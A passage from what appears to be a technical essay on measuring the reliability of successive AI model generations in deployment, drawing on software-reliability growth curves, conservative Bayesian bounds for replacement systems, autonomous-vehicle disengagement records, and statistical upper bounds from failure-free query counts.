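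Observing each generation over the same fixed window after release would also help, because it would compare models at the same age, before later adjustments accumulate. Williams and colleagues measured GPT-5.4 from 7 to 21 days after its release and extracted the results after the window closed.

Those adjustments can change the failure rate more than a new model does. Suppose the third generation caused 60 failures in its first 30 million queries. The developer then added a filter, and the next 60 million queries produced 30 failures. The average is 1 failure per million queries, but the rate was 2 before the filter and 0.5 after it. If the second generation's rate was 2.2, most of the improvement came from the filter, not the new model. Pan and colleagues recommend documenting every change to a prompt, policy, tool or workflow and retesting whatever it affects, because the earlier evidence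 may no longer hold. On a growth curve, each such change should start a new configuration.

Staged releases raise a different problem, since the first users are seldom typical. If a developer begins with security professionals and adds the general public a month later, the failure rate can change sharply even if the model stays the same. But a staged release also puts two generations in service at once. Assigning users to them at random would make the comparison fair, because both models would receive the same kinds of request in the same weeks.

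### The developer's exposure and the model's exposure

Exposure summed over all generations describes the developer's process, including what the developer has learned from past failures. It describes the model now in service much less well, because that model may never have received most of the queries counted.

In the invented example, the deployment curve and the third generation's own record give different failure rates. The curve has an exponent of 0.54 and a cumulative rate of 1.2 failures per million queries, which implies a current rate of about 0.65 per million. The third generation itself had 90 failures in 90 million queries, or 1 per million, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.2. The curve's estimate falls below this interval because the power law assumes that improvement continued throughout the period. If the third generation was frozen, its failure rate didn't fall while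 it was in use. The 0.65 is better read as a forecast for the fourth generation, provided improvement continues at the same pace.

When the fourth generation launches, the process has accumulated 100 million queries, all from earlier generations. The curve forecasts 0.65 failures per million queries, but direct evidence can't confirm this quickly. If 13 failures occurred in the new model's first 20 million queries, the estimated rate would match the forecast exactly, but the interval would still run from 0.35 to 1.1. The analyst therefore has to decide how much of the old record to carry over.

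Littlewood and colleagues examined this decision for safety-critical software. Regulators already accept informal versions of the argument. The US Food and Drug Administration has a simplified route for medical devices that are substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and French railway law requires changes to leave safety at least as good as before.

The researchers let an assessor state a confidence $c$ that the new system is no worse than the old one. They then search all the prior beliefs consistent with that statement for the one that gives the most pessimistic result. If the old system is known to fail with probability $p_A$ per demand, the new one's expected failure probability before any testing can be as high as

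$$c\,p_A + (1-c)\times 1$$

With probability $c$, the new system is no worse than the old one. Otherwise, it could fail on every demand. If $p_A$, the old system's failure rate, is 0.001 and we are 90% confident that the new system is no worse, the upper bound on the new system's failure rate is about 0.10, or 100 times the old rate. Almost all of that bound comes from the remaining 10% doubt about the new system.

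Failure-free tests lower this bound quickly, but only to a point. In one example, the assessor is 99% sure that the old system's failure probability is at most 0.001 and 90% sure that the new system is no worse. The bound is 0.00104 after 1,000 failure-free tests and 0.001 after 10,000, and further tests cannot lower it. The assessor has expressed no confidence that the old system's failure probability is well below 0.001, so the most pessimistic reading is that both systems have a failure probability of exactly 0.001.

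A fuller description of the old system removes the floor if the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse, and lowers it otherwise. In the next table, the assessor has a complete probability distribution for the old system, with a mean of about 100 failures per 100,000 demands. The middle columns give Littlewood and colleagues' worst-case estimates for the new system. The last column applies the ordinary Bayesian formula, starting from the old system's distribution. All figures are expected failures per 100,000 demands.

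| Failure-free tests | 90% sure the new system is no worse | Certain it is no worse | Old distribution used for the new system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 65 | 50 | 47 |
| 10,000 | 24 | 14 | 8 |
| 100,000 | 11 | 2.6 | 0.9 |

Treating a replacement that is certainly no worse than the old system as equal to it is too optimistic, even though it seems cautious. The last column shows that the error is a factor of about three after 100,000 tests. If the old system might have been very unreliable, an equally unreliable replacement would soon fail, so a clean record would rule it out. But a replacement that improved from very unreliable to mediocre could easily pass the same tests, and the ordinary calculation gives too little weight to that possibility.

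For AI models, even moderate confidence that the new version is no worse can be hard to justify. Williams and colleagues compare deployment failure rates for nine types of disallowed content across three successive pairs of models. The newer model had the lower rate in 13 of the 27 comparisons. Changes in usage and system prompts also affected these rates, but the results give little support for assuming 90% confidence in any one category. Littlewood and colleagues suggest 50% as a conservative value for this confidence in ordinary bug-fixing, where they expect programmers to succeed more often than they make things worse.

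Their analysis also assumes that the system's function and environment stay the same. They cite the inertial platform of the Ariane IV rocket, which engineers reused in Ariane V because they wrongly believed the new conditions were no more demanding. A language model faces a similar change when users begin to trust it with longer tasks, even if its weights stay the same.

### What autonomous-vehicle records add

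Developers of self-driving cars have records that pair failures with exposure, which language-model developers rarely publish. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) analyses road tests by four companies in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The failures are disengagements, which can follow a warning from the car or a test driver's decision to take over.

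They modelled the disengagement rate of vehicle $i$ on day $t$ as

$$\lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0(t)\,x_i(t)$$

where $x_i(t)$ is the distance driven that day, in thousands of miles, and $\lambda_0(t)$ is the rate per thousand miles. The model therefore separates two jobs that a single exposure axis usually combines. Miles are the denominator, while improvement is measured over calendar days. A car that is parked for a month adds no exposure, and a busy month doesn't look like a decline in reliability.

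The table gives their results per thousand miles. Its last column is a rough conversion to a growth slope in miles. Under a power law, the final rate is $b$ times the average rate, so the slope is one minus the ratio of the final rate to the average rate.

| Company | Vehicles | Miles | Disengagements | Average rate | Rate at start | Rate at end | Approximate slope in miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
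| Waymo | 123 | 2.71 million | 224 | 0.083 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4 |
| Cruise | 304 | 1.28 million | 154 | 0.120 | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| Pony AI | 23 | 191,000 | 43 | 0.225 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Zoox | 32 | 98,000 | 58 | 0.593 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |

Three of the slopes fall within NIST's usual range, but they are only approximate. The published rates are rounded, and the slopes have the starting-point problem described above because the record leaves out earlier testing, which at Waymo began in 2009.

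Pony AI's hundredfold improvement is also less certain than it looks. All of its disengagements in the first 200 days came from two cars that drove about 10 miles a day. A few disengagements over so little distance produce a very high rate with a wide uncertainty band. Early deployment of an AI model could mislead in the same way if a handful of testers generated both the first failures and nearly all the first queries.

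Hong and colleagues compared three standard software-reliability curves with a flexible one that can follow any rising cumulative count. The flexible curve fitted better for every company except Zoox, and none of the standard curves fitted Pony AI's record well. They found no sign that cars within a fleet differed in reliability, but the data don't include driving speed, type of road or vehicle model, so they wouldn't show whether a company had lowered its rate by moving to easier roads.

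Other researchers have used distance as the growth axis. Hong and colleagues cite a 2018 analysis in which Banerjee and others regressed disengagements per mile on cumulative miles, using data from 2016 and 2017. Distance and calendar time give different forecasts when testing pauses, as query counts and calendar time do.

Newer studies account for uncertainty more carefully. Pan and colleagues keep mileage as the denominator but allow monthly disengagement counts to vary more than a Poisson process would. If the variance is four times the Poisson value, every confidence interval is twice as wide. Deployment failures of language models probably need the same allowance, because one popular prompt or faulty update can produce many related failures in a week.

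Disengagements are far more common than crashes, so a falling disengagement rate doesn't establish that a car is safe. A second group of researchers has used the conservative Bayesian approach for severe events. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies improvement arguments like Littlewood and colleagues' to vehicles. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) then drops the assumption that each mile, or each demand, is independent of the next.

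Their reason is that failures can cluster. A sudden change in driving conditions may cause a car to make several mistakes in a row, and a corrupted internal state can make further failures more likely. They found that each additional failure greatly increases the amount of testing needed to support a claim. But in some scenarios, a record with no failures justified less confidence than a record with a few, because isolated failures suggest that the system doesn't fail in long bursts, while a clean record may only mean that no burst has happened yet.

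### Severe failures and clean records

A growth curve works by learning from failures, which makes it a poor tool for failures that must not happen. Under the power law, halving the failure intensity requires exposure to grow by a factor of $2^{1/(1-b)}$. Cumulative failures then grow by a factor of

$$2^{\,b/(1-b)}$$

Suppose a product has caused five severe failures. At a growth slope of 0.5, it will cause another five before the failure rate halves. At 0.3, it will cause about 20 more, and at 0.6, about three more. Developers can prevent some of these failures by learning from near misses and red-team findings, or by using forecasts such as those of Jones and colleagues, but then the evidence no longer comes from severe failures in deployment.

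If no severe failure has occurred, there is no slope to fit. The record supports only an upper bound on the failure rate. When each of $n$ independent queries fails with probability $p$, the chance of seeing no failures is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest failure rate that the record can't exclude at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A hundred million queries without a severe failure therefore show, at 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 1 in 33 million. They don't show that it is zero or falling. At 99% confidence, the bound for $n$ queries without a failure is $4.6/n$. A single failure raises the 95% bound from $3/n$ to $4.7/n$, so a developer would need 58% more queries to support the same claim.

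The bound also assumes that the developer would have noticed a failure. If reviewers would catch only half of severe failures, it doubles to $6/n$, or 1 in 17 million. Clustering weakens it too. Salako and Zhao use a model in which a failure is followed by another with probability $\lambda$. When failures are rare, the chance of a clean record is then approximately $e^{-np(1-\lambda)}$, which gives

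$$p \lesssim \frac{3}{n(1-\lambda)}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.9, failures come in bursts of ten on average, and the bound for 100 million queries rises to about 1 in 3.3 million. The queries would also have to resemble future use, because a record of no failures on recipes and essays gives little information about a model that will soon control payments.

Each new generation restarts the count of queries, except for any evidence the developer can justify carrying over. A model that handles 1 billion queries a day during six months of service answers about 180 billion in total. Even with no severe failures, that record would only rule out rates above 1 in 61 billion, or about six severe failures a year at that volume, and the developer would already be replacing the model by then.
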